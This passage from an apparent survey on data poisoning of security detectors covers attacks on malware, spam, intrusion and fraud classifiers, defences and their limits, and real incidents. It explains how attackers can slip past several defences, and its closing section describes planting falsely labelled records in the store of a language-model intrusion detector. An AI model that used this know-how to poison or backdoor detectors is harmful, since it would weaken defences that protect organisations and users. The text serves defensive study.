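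Before poisoning, 26.1% of the disguised malware evaded the detector. When the added files made up 0.5% of the training data and all had the wrong label, 92.8% evaded it. The F1 score on ordinary files was 0.996 before and after, so a defender who monitored only that score would not have noticed the attack.

When no more than 10% of the added files had the wrong label, the result reversed and the detector usually got better at catching disguised malware, because it learned what the disguises look like from the correctly labelled files. When 20% or more were mislabelled, it got worse whatever the poison budget. On a second, more varied dataset, where 72.9% of disguised malware evaded the detector before any files were added, the added files still helped when 20% of them had the wrong label.

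The break-even point therefore depends on the data, and the 92.8% figure may be unusually high. The detector in that test was trained on a narrow set of malware families and caught only 27.5% of the malware in the second dataset, so it may have been easier to mislead than a detector with broader training.

Košťál and Jureček set the share of wrong labels themselves and did not measure how often a real labeller makes this mistake. If the labels came from VirusTotal, the share would probably be small, because many engines still caught the malware altered with Bi-Iocane. An attacker who uploaded disguised malware might then improve the victim's detector. Unlike Bi-Iocane, this attack also requires control of the test input, because the attacker has to disguise the later malware too.

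### False reports from email users

Email providers often let users label messages by clicking "spam" or "not spam". A provider can collect millions of judgements this way, but spammers can open accounts too. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) reports that spammers used bots to control large numbers of compromised webmail accounts and mark their own messages as "not spam", which it calls a vote gaming attack. The provider's filter then treats the spam as legitimate mail, so the spammer can keep sending from the same addresses for longer.

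Suppose a filter that uses the SpamBayes formula from the previous section is trained on 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate emails. The name of a spammer's website appears in 100 of the spam emails and none of the legitimate ones, so it scores 0.995, where 1 is typical of spam. The spammer then sends 100 more emails containing the name to accounts they control and reports them all as "not spam". The score falls to 0.52, so the name no longer helps the filter tell spam from legitimate email.

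Without the false reports, the filter would have labelled the extra copies "spam" and the score would have stayed close to 1. False reports can move a word's score in either direction, whereas correctly labelled spam can only make its words look more like spam. That limit is why the attacks on SpamBayes blocked legitimate mail but did not let a spammer's own messages through.

A spammer can also report legitimate mail as spam to get another sender blocked. *SocialFilter* (2009), which proposes a system for sharing spam reports, considers spammers who do this and also avoid reporting one another. The competitor's-name attack that Cinà and colleagues imagine has the same aim, but here the attacker relies on a false label and doesn't have to write any messages.

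Reporting an email usually takes slightly more access than sending one. *Enforcing Bulk Mail Classification* proposes that providers accept a complaint only from someone who received the message, and only once per message. HostDime, a hosting company, ignores reports about mail that its filter hasn't already seen. Spammers who want to report their own spam as legitimate therefore need accounts that receive it. They can register accounts themselves, which counts as public-interface access, or take over other people's, which counts as a foothold. As an example of registering accounts, Virus Bulletin (2010) describes a spammer whom Microsoft sued over phony ones. An attacker who wants to report a competitor's newsletter as spam first has to subscribe to it.

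As with antivirus engines, the number of false verdicts an attacker needs depends on how the defender combines verdicts. A provider that counts every report equally gives the most power to whoever controls the most accounts. SocialFilter gives less weight to users whose reports disagree with other users' reports. In tests, false reports caused few additional false alarms in SocialFilter, while a rival system that couldn't detect them blocked more legitimate mail. Reports from a stolen account may be harder to discount than those from a new one, because the account's owner may have spent years reporting spam honestly.

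## Defences and the access each one assumes

A defence against poisoning depends on the attacker being unable to change something, such as a set of trusted files, data collected before the attack began or a log of who supplied each sample. An attacker who can change it can usually get round the defence. A defence that works against poisoned uploads may therefore do nothing against an intruder in the data store. Many defences also come from computer vision, where Cinà and colleagues sorted more than 70 into six families in 2022. Good results on images may not carry over to malware or network traffic.

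### Rejecting samples that lower accuracy

RONI, short for Reject on Negative Impact, tests training samples one at a time. The defender trains the detector with and without a sample, compares the two versions on trusted data, and rejects the sample if it lowers accuracy by more than a threshold. The average effect of the samples in the training set determines the threshold.

Researchers proposed RONI (Reject On Negative Impact) for spam filters, where the attacker can send mail but can't alter the trusted messages. It is suited to detecting the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, because a single email containing 90,000 words changes so many word scores that its effect should be visible on its own.

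Other attacks do harm only when several poisoned files are combined. Suppose the defender of the small malware detector from earlier has two trusted benign files, which score 2 and 4, and two trusted malicious files, which score 6 and 8. The detector's midpoint is 5, so it gets all four right. The attacker submits two files that score 10 and gets both labelled "benign". Either file alone moves the midpoint to exactly 6. The detector passes only files that score below the midpoint, so it still gets all four trusted files right, and RONI accepts the new file. Together, the two new files move the midpoint to 6.6, and the detector passes the malicious file that scores 6.

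The defender could instead start from the full training set and remove one file at a time. That would expose both files here, because removing either one corrects the mistake. But if the attacker adds a third copy, removing any one of the three leaves the midpoint at 6.6, so the mistake remains. StingRay similarly produces more samples than it needs, to survive defences that test only part of the data.

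A targeted attack is even harder for RONI to catch, because the target is unlikely to be among the trusted files. An attacker with pipeline access might also alter the trusted files so that the poison appears to improve accuracy.

### Working back from a known mistake

Suciu and colleagues designed a targeted variant, tRONI, for a defender who has already noticed that the detector misjudged a particular sample and knows the right answer. It looks for the training samples that caused the mistake:

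1. The defender draws many small subsets of the training data and keeps those that produce a detector with the correct verdict on the target.
2. They add one suspect sample to each subset and retrain.
3. They count how many of the retrained detectors now misjudge the target.
4. If the share is above a threshold, they discard the suspect sample.
5. They repeat the process with lower thresholds to find samples with smaller effects.

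The subsets have to be small, or a single sample would make no measurable difference. tRONI tests samples individually, so it can miss a group of samples that are harmful only in combination. It also can't prevent the first mistake, and a defender who never learns that a piece of malware got through has no mistake to investigate.

### Voting across time periods

Cretu and colleagues proposed micromodels in 2008 to clean the training data of network intrusion detectors. The defender divides the data by time period and trains a small model on each period. The defender then runs every model on all the training data and removes whatever the majority flag as suspicious. Suciu and colleagues explain that the defence relies on accurate timestamps and on attacks being short enough to affect only a few of the models.

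Suppose a defender has 25 days of traffic and trains one micromodel per day. An intruder who sends unusual traffic on five days might mislead five micromodels, but the other 20 still flag the traffic and the defender removes it. An intruder who sends it on 13 days can mislead a majority and win the vote. The Boiling Frog attack, which gradually adds poison over weeks, and steady uploading by an outsider are therefore natural ways to defeat micromodels. Someone who can write to the stored archive doesn't need to wait, because they can insert poison into every period at once or change the timestamps.

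The same rule also removes legitimate changes. If the company installed a new backup program five days ago, 20 of the 25 models have never seen its traffic and may flag it. The program might have to run for 13 days before the detector learns to accept it. A longer history makes an attacker wait longer, but it delays learning about new programs by just as much.

### Results against StingRay

Suciu and colleagues tested all three defences against StingRay, giving the attacker full knowledge of the detector. They used a version of RONI that needs no trusted data, because they considered this more realistic. The table gives the share of successful attacks that each defence undid. The figure in brackets is the detector's performance afterwards, as a percentage of its performance before the attack.

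| Defence | Android malware detector | Exploit predictor | Data breach predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RONI | 0% (98%) | 0% (97%) | Did not finish |
| tRONI | 15% (98%) | 40% (67%) | 20% (96%) |
| Micromodels | Rejected all the training data | 0% (33%) | 55% (91%) |

The malware figures cover only 97 attacks because RONI took too long on the rest. The number of models RONI has to train grows in proportion to the size of the training set, which makes it impractical for large neural networks.

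Micromodels did best on the breach predictor, whose features track an organisation's record over time. On the exploit predictor, they identified the poisoned samples but also discarded many genuine examples of exploited vulnerabilities. After this cleaning, the predictor kept only a third of its performance. For most defenders, that is worse than the targeted attack itself, which had left overall performance unchanged.

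### Partition and vote

The defences described so far try to find poisoned samples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead limits how much each one can do, even if it goes undetected. The defender splits the training data into *k* separate parts, using a hash function that computes a number from each sample's contents to assign it to a part. The defender then trains one model on each part and takes a vote. As long as training is reproducible, so that the same data always gives the same model, adding or removing a sample changes only one part and at most one vote.

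Suppose 250 models vote on a file, and 170 call it malicious while 80 call it benign. Each vote that changes sides reduces the margin of 90 by two. After 45 changes the vote is tied at 125 to 125, so the result depends on the tie rule. If ties count as malicious, the verdict survives any 45 added or removed samples. If ties count as benign, it survives only 44. In general, when the winning class has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the number of changes tolerated is

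(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*)/2, rounded down,

where *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. This number is called a certificate. It applies to one file at a time, so the defender may have a strong certificate for one verdict and none for the next.

Altering a stored sample counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may enter another. The verdict in the example therefore stays the same with up to 22 altered samples. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which one poisoned sample is enough to change a model's vote, but real attacks may need several per model.

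Levine and Feizi also developed a version that defends against attackers who can change only labels. Every model learns from all the samples but sees the labels for only its own part, so it has much more data to work with. The access this version assumes closely matches that of the bribed annotator described earlier, who can't alter samples. The defence doesn't cover an outsider who spoofs labels, because that attacker has to submit new files.

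In both versions, a larger certificate comes with lower accuracy. The table gives results on two image datasets, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs). "Changes tolerated" is the number of changes at which half of all test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy, any change | Changes tolerated | Accuracy, labels only | Label changes tolerated |
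|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None | 89.0% | 392 |

On the harder photographs, splitting the data further made the models so inaccurate that the certificates shrank. With 1,000 models, the ensemble classified fewer than half the images correctly, so it could not meet the standard for any number of changes.

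A malware detector could have the same problem when a malware family is rare. If the training set has 100 files from a new family and the defender splits the set among 250 models, about two thirds of the models will be trained on none of those files. A different method might not do much better. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partitioning comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, provided the models learn from as little data as possible.

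### When the certificate is useful

The certificate is most useful against an outsider who can get only a few samples into the training set. Yang, Wang and colleagues used between 5 and 100 mislabelled files to change the verdict on one program. An ensemble of 250 models would be guaranteed to keep its verdict against 100 such files if it voted about 225 to 25 on that program. The voting defence they tested barely reduced the attack's success. However, an ensemble of *k* models can never guarantee a verdict against more than *k*/2 changes, so a small one could not guarantee it against 100 files.

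The attack on Windows malware detectors by Severi, Meyer and colleagues used 6,000 poisoned files in a training set of 600,000. To tolerate that many, a defender would need at least 12,000 models, each trained on about 50 files. Models trained on so little data would probably be too inaccurate for their predictions to agree.

Counting samples also works badly against an attacker with a foothold, because one compromised host can generate thousands of records. The defender could instead assign all of a host's records to the same model. By the same reasoning as before, a vote of 170 to 80 would then survive 44 or 45 compromised hosts, however much traffic they sent. Each model would learn from fewer hosts, though, and might mistake unfamiliar behaviour on the others for an attack.

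The certificate gives no protection against an attacker who can rewrite the whole data store. This attacker can poison all 250 parts and make every model classify their malware as benign. The vote is then 250 to 0 and the certificate is about 125, the highest possible. The calculation is still correct, since no training set within about 125 changes of the poisoned one would produce a different verdict, but the clean training set is much further away than that. An attacker who can edit the training code or the finished models could also change the result without touching the data.

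### Certificates for backdoored malware

In a backdoor attack, the attacker also changes the file that the detector will classify. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting still protects against this if the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. That condition can fail, since the generated traffic trigger described earlier also worked against an unpoisoned neural network.

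*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2023) removes the assumption by adding a second check. A model's verdict counts only if it provably stays the same when an attacker changes up to a set number of the file's features. Otherwise, the model abstains. Suppose 170 of 250 models certify a file as malicious, 40 certify it as benign and 40 abstain. The defender has to count the abstentions as votes for "benign", because the trigger might turn them all into such votes. The margin is 170 − 80 = 90, so the verdict again survives 44 or 45 changes to the training data.

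On the EMBER malware data, PECAN reduced the average success rate of Severi, Meyer and colleagues' backdoor from 66.37% to 2.19%. Earlier defences without guarantees failed against this backdoor even when the attacker poisoned only 0.1% of the training data.

The guarantee covers only triggers that change no more features than the defender allowed for. This limit is hard to set for real programs because one change to a file can alter many features. A higher limit covers more triggers but makes the proof harder, so more models are likely to abstain.

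The same three researchers had taken a different approach in *BagFlip* (2022). BagFlip trains many models on random selections of the data, randomly changes some of the values in both the training samples and the file under test, and takes a vote among the models. Its certificate assumes that the attacker alters existing samples. An outsider who uploads files adds new ones, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to the attacker that malware companies face most often. PECAN's certificate covers insertions and deletions, and takes seconds to compute, compared with hours for BagFlip. PECAN also doesn't need the noise in the training data that made BagFlip inaccurate on some datasets.

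### Repairing a finished model

All these methods assume that the defender controls training. A customer who buys a finished model has no training set to clean or divide. The customer can measure the model's accuracy on their own files, but a backdoor barely affects it. *PBP* (2024) addresses this situation by trying to remove backdoors from malware classifiers after training, as Høyheim and colleagues did for intrusion detectors.

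Such a repair could also help a defender whose training data is poisoned in ways nobody has identified. But the backdoor may return if the defender retrains on the same data, and an attacker who still has write access to the model could reinsert it.

### Recording and limiting sources

A defender can also control what enters the training set and who can change it. Provenance is a record of where each sample came from, when it arrived and who labelled it. It makes the damage from poisoning easier to undo, though it doesn't stop the poisoning. If a company discovers that a laptop has been infected for three months, it can delete that laptop's traffic and retrain. Without that record, it might have to discard three months of traffic from every machine.

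The record can also expose later tampering if it includes a cryptographic fingerprint of each sample and label. To avoid detection, an intruder who alters a stored sample would also have to alter its fingerprint, so the record needs to be on a system that users of the data store can't write to. Fingerprints can also reveal that a downloaded dataset differs from the original. They don't help if the publisher is the attacker, or if a sample was already poisoned when it arrived.

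Limiting how much data each contributor can supply restricts the attacker's share. In Kloft and Laskov's analysis, an attacker who supplies 1% of the accepted traffic can move a running mean by about 0.01 radii on average, while one who supplies 20% can move it by 0.25. If a defender with 100 machines limits each to 1% of the training data, the attacker has to compromise 20 of them to get the larger shift.

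Limits are weaker at a public interface, where one person can open many accounts. If a file-scanning service accepted ten training files per account, an attacker would need 600 accounts to supply 6,000 files. Getting that many accounts is an obstacle, but spammers have controlled large numbers of webmail accounts. Limiting the number of samples also does little if a single sample can have a large effect, as in the dictionary attack.

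Strict limits can exclude a lot of honest data. If one trusted partner supplies 500,000 of a feed's million files, a limit of 10,000 files per source would discard 490,000 of them. A defender could exempt the partner, but an attacker who compromised the partner would then face no limit. In the federated oilfield experiment described earlier, a tight limit combined with a check on each update's direction rejected 43.5% of honest updates.

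### Waiting and checking labels again

A waiting period like EMBER2024's 30 days defends against an attacker whose malware gets a benign label only because antivirus engines don't detect it yet. A similar delay gives a network operator time to discover an infected host before training on its traffic.

Waiting does not help against a clean-label attack, because the labels are already correct. It may not help against AndroVenom either, since the engines are correctly flagging a malicious file and their verdict is unlikely to change. Thirty days is also sometimes too short, as with the app in Salem and colleagues' study that engines flagged only years later.

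The delay makes a deployed detector out of date, though it does not affect benchmark results. At the estimated rate of 560,000 new malware samples a day, a 30-day delay leaves the latest 16.8 million out of the training data. A defender could reduce this gap by training immediately on files from trusted sources and delaying only public uploads.

Independent relabelling means asking a different labeller to check the first one's work. It helps most when the two use different evidence, because an attacker who removes a pattern that antivirus engines look for may not fool an analyst who runs the program. Analysts can't examine millions of files, so a defender might check a random selection. The chance of finding at least one false label in *m* random samples is

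1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*,

where *p* is the share of the data with false labels. In Høyheim and colleagues' intrusion experiment, about 0.5% of the records had false labels. Checking 1,000 records would reveal at least one with a probability of over 99%, assuming that the analyst recognises it. For a targeted attack that mislabels 0.06% of the data, the probability is only 45%. Even a successful check finds one or two of the false labels, so the defender would still have to search for the rest.

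Automatic checks cover all the data but reject some clean samples. Dolejš and colleagues' three-model filter discarded 15.5% of the clean files, and the neighbour check that Lan and colleagues tried made some detectors much less accurate without stopping the attack. None of these label checks detects a clean-label backdoor. To find one, a defender would have to look for unusual features, but this worked against only some of the triggers Utomo and colleagues tested.

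### Separation of duties

Someone inside the pipeline may be able to bypass every control described so far. They can add samples after the filters have run, change labels after the audit or edit the list of trusted contributors. Separation of duties makes this harder by dividing write access among several people. One person might manage the samples, another the labels and a third the training code, while a fourth keeps the trusted test files and approves each new model.

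If no single account can write both samples and labels, one bribed annotator or stolen password isn't enough to plant a backdoor like the one in Høyheim and colleagues' experiment. The trusted files need particular protection, because RONI depends on them and a defender may also use them to set the detector's alarm threshold.

A defender can also make the data store append-only, so that ordinary accounts can add samples but can't alter or delete old ones. An intruder with such an account can then poison the data only by adding samples, visibly and in limited quantities. The partition-and-vote certificate holds again if the intruder adds no more samples than the certificate tolerates, which is at most half the vote margin.

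These arrangements fail if the people involved collude, or if an administrator can use all their accounts. A company that outsources training usually can't enforce them, because it doesn't control the supplier's staff or systems. They also slow routine work, and a small company may have only one engineer who understands the detector.

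## How realistic each level of access is in each detection setting

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. For a real attacker to get similar results, five things have to be true:

- The attacker can get the access that the attack requires.
- The defender trains on the data that this access lets the attacker influence.
- The attacker can afford to supply enough samples.
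- The effect survives retraining for long enough to be useful.
- Poisoning serves the attacker better than something simpler, such as evasion.

The five conditions can be unlikely to all hold even when each one is likely. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all five would hold about 17% of the time.

Retraining can force an attacker to keep adding poisoned data. Suppose a malware detector trains only on files from the last 90 days, and the attacker needs 6,000 poisoned files in the training set, as in one of the backdoor tests by Severi, Meyer and colleagues. The attacker then has to get about 67 new files accepted every day to keep the backdoor working.

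Whether evasion is simpler than poisoning depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose a malware author needs two hours to disguise each new file. Preparing and uploading poison takes 200 hours, after which adding the trigger to a file takes half an hour. Poisoning then saves an hour and a half per file, so it takes less time overall from the 134th file onward, if the backdoor lasts that long. But an attacker who wants a detector to block somebody else's file can't use evasion, because they don't control that file. This may be why the best-documented incidents involve false alarms.

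### Who can reach the training data

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey, conducted between April and July 2023, of 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Of the participants, 71.6% said that their training data was inaccessible to outsiders, and 6.6% said that it was public. But an inaccessible dataset can still be built from material that outsiders could change. Among the participants with inaccessible data, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, or about a third of the whole sample. Another 10% of that group took more than three quarters of their training data from public sources.

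Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with the attacks that Cinà and colleagues had reviewed. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data and the other three altered more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 altered between 10% and 30% and the rest altered less. Few participants drew 10% to 30% of their data from public sources, and most drew either none or a lot. Even for companies that drew a lot, that share may overstate the risk, because one attacker can rarely change everything a company downloads.

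This criticism applies less to attacks on security systems. The review by Cinà and colleagues focused on images, while the malware backdoors described earlier needed to poison between 0.1% and 2% of the training set. Some attacks need more, such as AndroVenom's availability attack, which did serious damage only at 10% and only to some detectors.

The survey is also a limited guide to security companies. The participants all spoke English, came mostly from Europe and North America, and described their own systems. Only 13.7% of them, about 37 people, worked for cybersecurity companies. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at around 6% for the whole sample, but for a group of 37 it would be about 16 percentage points. The questions fit security systems badly too. An email provider could truthfully answer that outsiders can't access its training data and that none of it comes from public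 sources, yet still train on messages and reports that spammers send.

The supplier of a pretrained model, or an intruder at the supplier, has a kind of pipeline access and could plant a backdoor in advance. In the survey, 48.1% of participants adapted models that someone else had trained. Models can also be exposed in storage. Trend Micro, a security company, counted 1,453 AI models in exposed online registries. It also submitted a case of what it calls a real-world data poisoning attack on a cloud-hosted model to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A malware or intrusion detector stored the same way would be open to the same kind of tampering.

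### Attacks on antivirus companies

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small utility as malware. Jia and Batchelder report in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that the mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. They concluded that someone had attacked the company's automated systems the day before.

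Batchelder, who directed antimalware research at Microsoft, gave Reuters more detail in 2015, in a story iTnews also ran as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. Someone had inserted malicious code into a legitimate printer file, and Microsoft's software quarantined the normal file too because it looked so much like the altered one. Over the following months, his team found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look bad. AndroVenom uses almost the same method on Android apps, so a form of label spoofing had worked against a major company 12 years before Lan and colleagues published their tests.

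Other companies had similar problems. In their October conference slides, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia (2013) reported receiving thousands of crafted files and suspicious telemetry reports every month. They believed the attackers were probing for weak points, poisoning data sources and exploiting the way companies share samples. AVG's former chief technology officer told Reuters that AVG had received waves of bad samples about four times a year for roughly four years. The waves stopped after AVG added special filters and improved its detection engine.

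Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, says it was another victim. In a blog post, *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, its chief executive wrote that the company's products wrongly flagged the games client Steam, Mail.ru's game centre and the messaging program QQ in November 2012 (Kaspersky, 2015). He blamed a coordinated attack in which an unknown party used legitimate software with malicious code added to it.

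These accounts are good evidence that outsiders can get misleading files into a security company's collection and labelling systems, and that the resulting mistakes can reach customers. They are weaker evidence about training, because a system that automatically writes matching rules from new malware would make the same mistake as a statistical model retrained on it. The Microsoft incident also lasted only hours, because false alarms on popular software quickly lead to complaints, whereas an attack that let malware through would lead to none.

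### The allegations against Kaspersky Lab

Two former employees of Kaspersky Lab told Reuters in 2015 that the company had tricked rivals into flagging harmless files, on and off for more than ten years. They said the campaign peaked between 2009 and 2013 and was partly retaliation against companies that copied Kaspersky's detections. According to them, engineers added bad code to common software and sent the result to VirusTotal anonymously. Both spoke on condition of anonymity and declined to describe any specific attack in detail.

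Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied the allegations, pointed out that it had been among the victims in 2012, and said that antivirus companies had met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks. When Reuters asked about leaked emails two weeks after the first story, Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails might not be genuine and called the accusations false. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the Microsoft printer case, and nobody has publicly established who was responsible.

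The dispute has limited bearing on feasibility, because Microsoft, AVG and Kaspersky Lab all reported attacks on their own systems, and those reports don't depend on the allegations being true. If the allegations are true, the attacker was a rival with expert knowledge of antivirus engines, but the method required only the ability to upload files.

### How one wrong verdict spreads

Kaspersky Lab publicised one related experiment in 2010. VirusTotal received ten harmless files and was told that Kaspersky considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, up to 14 other companies had flagged them. iTnews credits Kaspersky with creating the files, while KrebsOnSecurity (2015) credits a German computer magazine.

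Boris Sharov, head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor of Kaspersky, told KrebsOnSecurity about a similar test. Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to an antivirus testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products still flagged the files, and a week later half of the products flagged them, although Dr.Web never had. Sharov concluded that many companies were following others instead of analysing files themselves.

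If companies copy one another's detections, a labelling rule that requires several detections protects less than it appears to, because an attacker who fools one trusted engine may not have to fool the others. This is presumably why EMBER2024 requires detections from unrelated products. But the 2010 experiment used more privilege than an ordinary upload, because it relied on a verdict that carried Kaspersky's name. An outsider would have to fool an engine to get that verdict.

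This copying may have decreased since. In 2015, security executives told Reuters that companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without checking it, and that such false alarms were much less of a problem.

### The VirusTotal case in MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS also lists an incident in which someone uploaded many variants of one ransomware program to VirusTotal within a short time. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, McAfee's researchers noticed that the samples all had the same compile time and found that someone had generated them with a tool that rewrites program code. Some of the variants could not run but still received the name of the ransomware family.

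The original case text, *added VirusTotal case-study*, also states that the variants poisoned the dataset used by models that identify the family. The vendors' verdicts alone don't establish this, because a vendor might have labelled the files without training on them, or trained on them without harming its detector. It isn't obvious that training on them would do harm, since they came from real ransomware. In Košťál and Jureček's experiments, adding disguised malware with mostly correct labels usually improved detection of similar files. The case is therefore good evidence that an outsider can fill a shared feed with unusual samples, but it gives little reason to think that doing so damages a detector.

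### Malware detection

For outsiders, getting a harmless file flagged is the most realistic kind of poisoning in this setting. Anyone can upload files, many companies collect them, and an attack on one program may need only 5 to 100 samples. Attackers succeeded with something very similar in the 2012 and 2013 incidents. Defences have improved, but the labels are still vulnerable. On average, about 26 VirusTotal engines flagged each harmless program that Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered.

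The second condition is less certain, because companies don't have to give public uploads much weight. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples of malware that uses AI and found only 12 on its customers' protected machines. The rest existed only in sandboxes, which are isolated systems for testing files, and on VirusTotal. Other types of malware may be distributed differently, but a company that trained mainly on files from customers' machines would see a different mix from one that trained on public uploads, and its detector would be harder to poison through VirusTotal.

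Backdoors are less plausible for an ordinary malware author. The attacker may need thousands of working programs, doesn't know whether the company will train on them, and can't predict how long the effect will last. A backdoor would also have to work better than evasion, which the attacker can buy. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes criminal services that test malware against all the antivirus products or disguise it until none detects it, sometimes with a warranty. A well-funded group that expects to exploit a weakness in the same detector for years has more reason to try a backdoor.

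Pipeline access is hard to get at a large antivirus company. It is easier to get at a smaller company that trains on a downloaded dataset or adapts someone else's model, because the attacker can go through the supplier of the dataset or model.

### Email filtering

Spammers already have the access they need because a filter has to read the messages they send. They can also gain some control over labels through the false reports described earlier.

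Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, gives the most direct evidence that attackers use this access to influence training. He reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly flagged large amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Unlike the antivirus incidents, these attempts targeted a system that he describes as a learned classifier.

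Bursztein doesn't claim any of the attempts worked, and Google's defences would have made success difficult. Gmail combined several classifiers with a reputation system for senders, so corrupting one classifier wouldn't necessarily get spam delivered. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to users who report a lot. He also recommends running a new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic to look for unexpected changes. He would also require the new classifier to label a trusted set of messages correctly before launch.

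How many samples an attacker needs depends heavily on the provider's size. Nelson and colleagues made SpamBayes useless by poisoning 1% of its training messages, about 100 emails. If a provider trained on 100 million messages, 1% would be a million. A large botnet could send that many, but would need many accounts to get around a limit on reports per user. A small organisation that retrains its own filter on everything it receives is much more exposed.

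Spammers also use evasion. Bursztein describes one who took advantage of Gmail displaying only the last of several identical attachments. The spammer put the names of reputable websites in an earlier, hidden attachment to make the message look trustworthy. Such tricks work immediately, but the provider can block them once someone notices. False reports take longer to work, but they could help with many later messages. An attacker who wants to block another sender's mail may have no option except poisoning, through false reports or correctly labelled spam.

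### Network intrusion detection

Intrusion detectors exist to catch attackers who have infected a machine, so many attackers in this setting have a foothold. It is less certain that they can influence training. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, an organisation that builds its own detector may take benign training samples from its own network and malicious ones from simulations or outside security feeds. An infected laptop can then add traffic to the benign samples. If the organisation buys a detector that the vendor trains elsewhere, the laptop's traffic may never reach the training set.

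A backdoor may require poisoning 0.1% of the training data. One infected host could realistically supply that many samples on a small network, but the intruder would need several hosts on a large one.

The intruder also has to stay undiscovered until the detector retrains, and then long enough to benefit. Someone who wants to steal files this week has no reason to wait, especially since modest changes to traffic can already hide some attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues showed this in an evasion test they considered very realistic. Poisoning makes more sense for an intruder who plans to stay for months and wants a reliable way to send data out.

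Kloft and Laskov's tests suggest that an outsider without a foothold may still be able to poison a detector that learns from requests to a public web server, at least if the site gets little traffic. All the evidence described here on poisoning network detectors comes from experiments on recorded or simulated traffic, so it is much weaker than the evidence for email.

### Industrial control

The public usually can't send anything to a plant's sensors, so poisoning there requires a foothold or pipeline access. A foothold on one remote sensor can be enough if the detector retrains on recent readings.

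The number of samples is the easiest condition to meet, since Kravchik and colleagues needed at most 39 stretches of false signal in their main tests. But they assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector. To get that information, an attacker would probably have to break into the plant's protected network or its supplier, and that access could give them better options than poisoning.

An attacker could skip the poisoning if the sabotage does its damage before anyone can respond to an alarm. For example, a tank might overflow 10 minutes after the false readings begin, when staff need 20 minutes to reach it. Poisoning is more useful for slow sabotage, such as wearing out a pump, where an early alarm would give operators time to intervene. This makes a patient, well-funded attacker the most plausible one.

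### Fraud and phishing detection

Fraud detectors score payments, accounts or reviews, and phishing detectors score messages and web pages. Both often depend on ordinary users for labels. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when a customer disputes it, and a browser company may learn about a phishing page from a user's report.

This could let outsiders influence labels in several ways. A fraudster could make many payments between accounts they control, using the same pattern they plan to use for theft. Nobody would dispute these payments, so the bank might label them legitimate. Someone could also dispute genuine purchases from a rival shop so that the detector learns to associate the shop with fraud.

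Such an attack would cost much more than sending spam. Suppose a bank trains on ten million payments a month and the attacker wants to supply 1% of them. At ten cents in fees each, those 100,000 payments would cost $10,000 a month. Getting enough accounts may be a bigger obstacle. If an account can make at most 50 payments a month without looking unusual, the attacker needs 2,000 accounts, and each must pass the bank's identity checks. The 1% figure comes from tests on other types of detector, so the share needed here could be much higher or lower.

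The nearest documented cases come from Bursztein, who reports that attackers use feedback systems against legitimate users and content. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app in the Apple and Google app stores. Bursztein also found a black-market post about using Google to eliminate a competitor. He warns that some attackers buy fake likes for someone else's content, hoping that the platform will punish the owner. He advises checking whether feedback is authentic and combining it with other evidence before penalising anyone.

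These cases show that people will organise large amounts of false feedback, but not that the feedback changed what a fraud or phishing detector learned, because ratings can change a ranking without any training.

For phishing gangs, evasion is often simpler than poisoning, as the 2016 attack on Chrome's phishing filter showed. Poisoning seems more plausible for getting a competitor's website or account blocked.

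### Detectors that look up past cases

Some newer detectors use retrieval-augmented generation. When a new connection arrives, the system finds the most similar records in a store of past cases and passes them, with their labels, to a language model, which classifies the connection. An attacker who adds a false record to the store doesn't change the model, so this isn't data poisoning in the strict sense. The record takes effect as soon as the system retrieves it, without retraining, and remains effective until someone removes it.

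In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (August 2026), Apurba, Hasan and colleagues poisoned an intrusion detector's store of 2,000 labelled traffic records. They copied records of real attacks, changed the copies' labels to "benign" and added them to the store. An attacker doesn't need to break into the store if it automatically imports records from outside threat feeds or from a database that several organisations share, but the system must accept the false label along with the record.

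The table gives the detector's macro-F1 on 499 connections, averaged over three runs, without any defence.

| False records, relative to the original store | Number of false records | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.270 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.265 |
| 5% | 100 | 0.242 |
| 10% | 200 | 0.225 |
| 20% | 400 | 0.201 |
| 30% | 600 | 0.167 |

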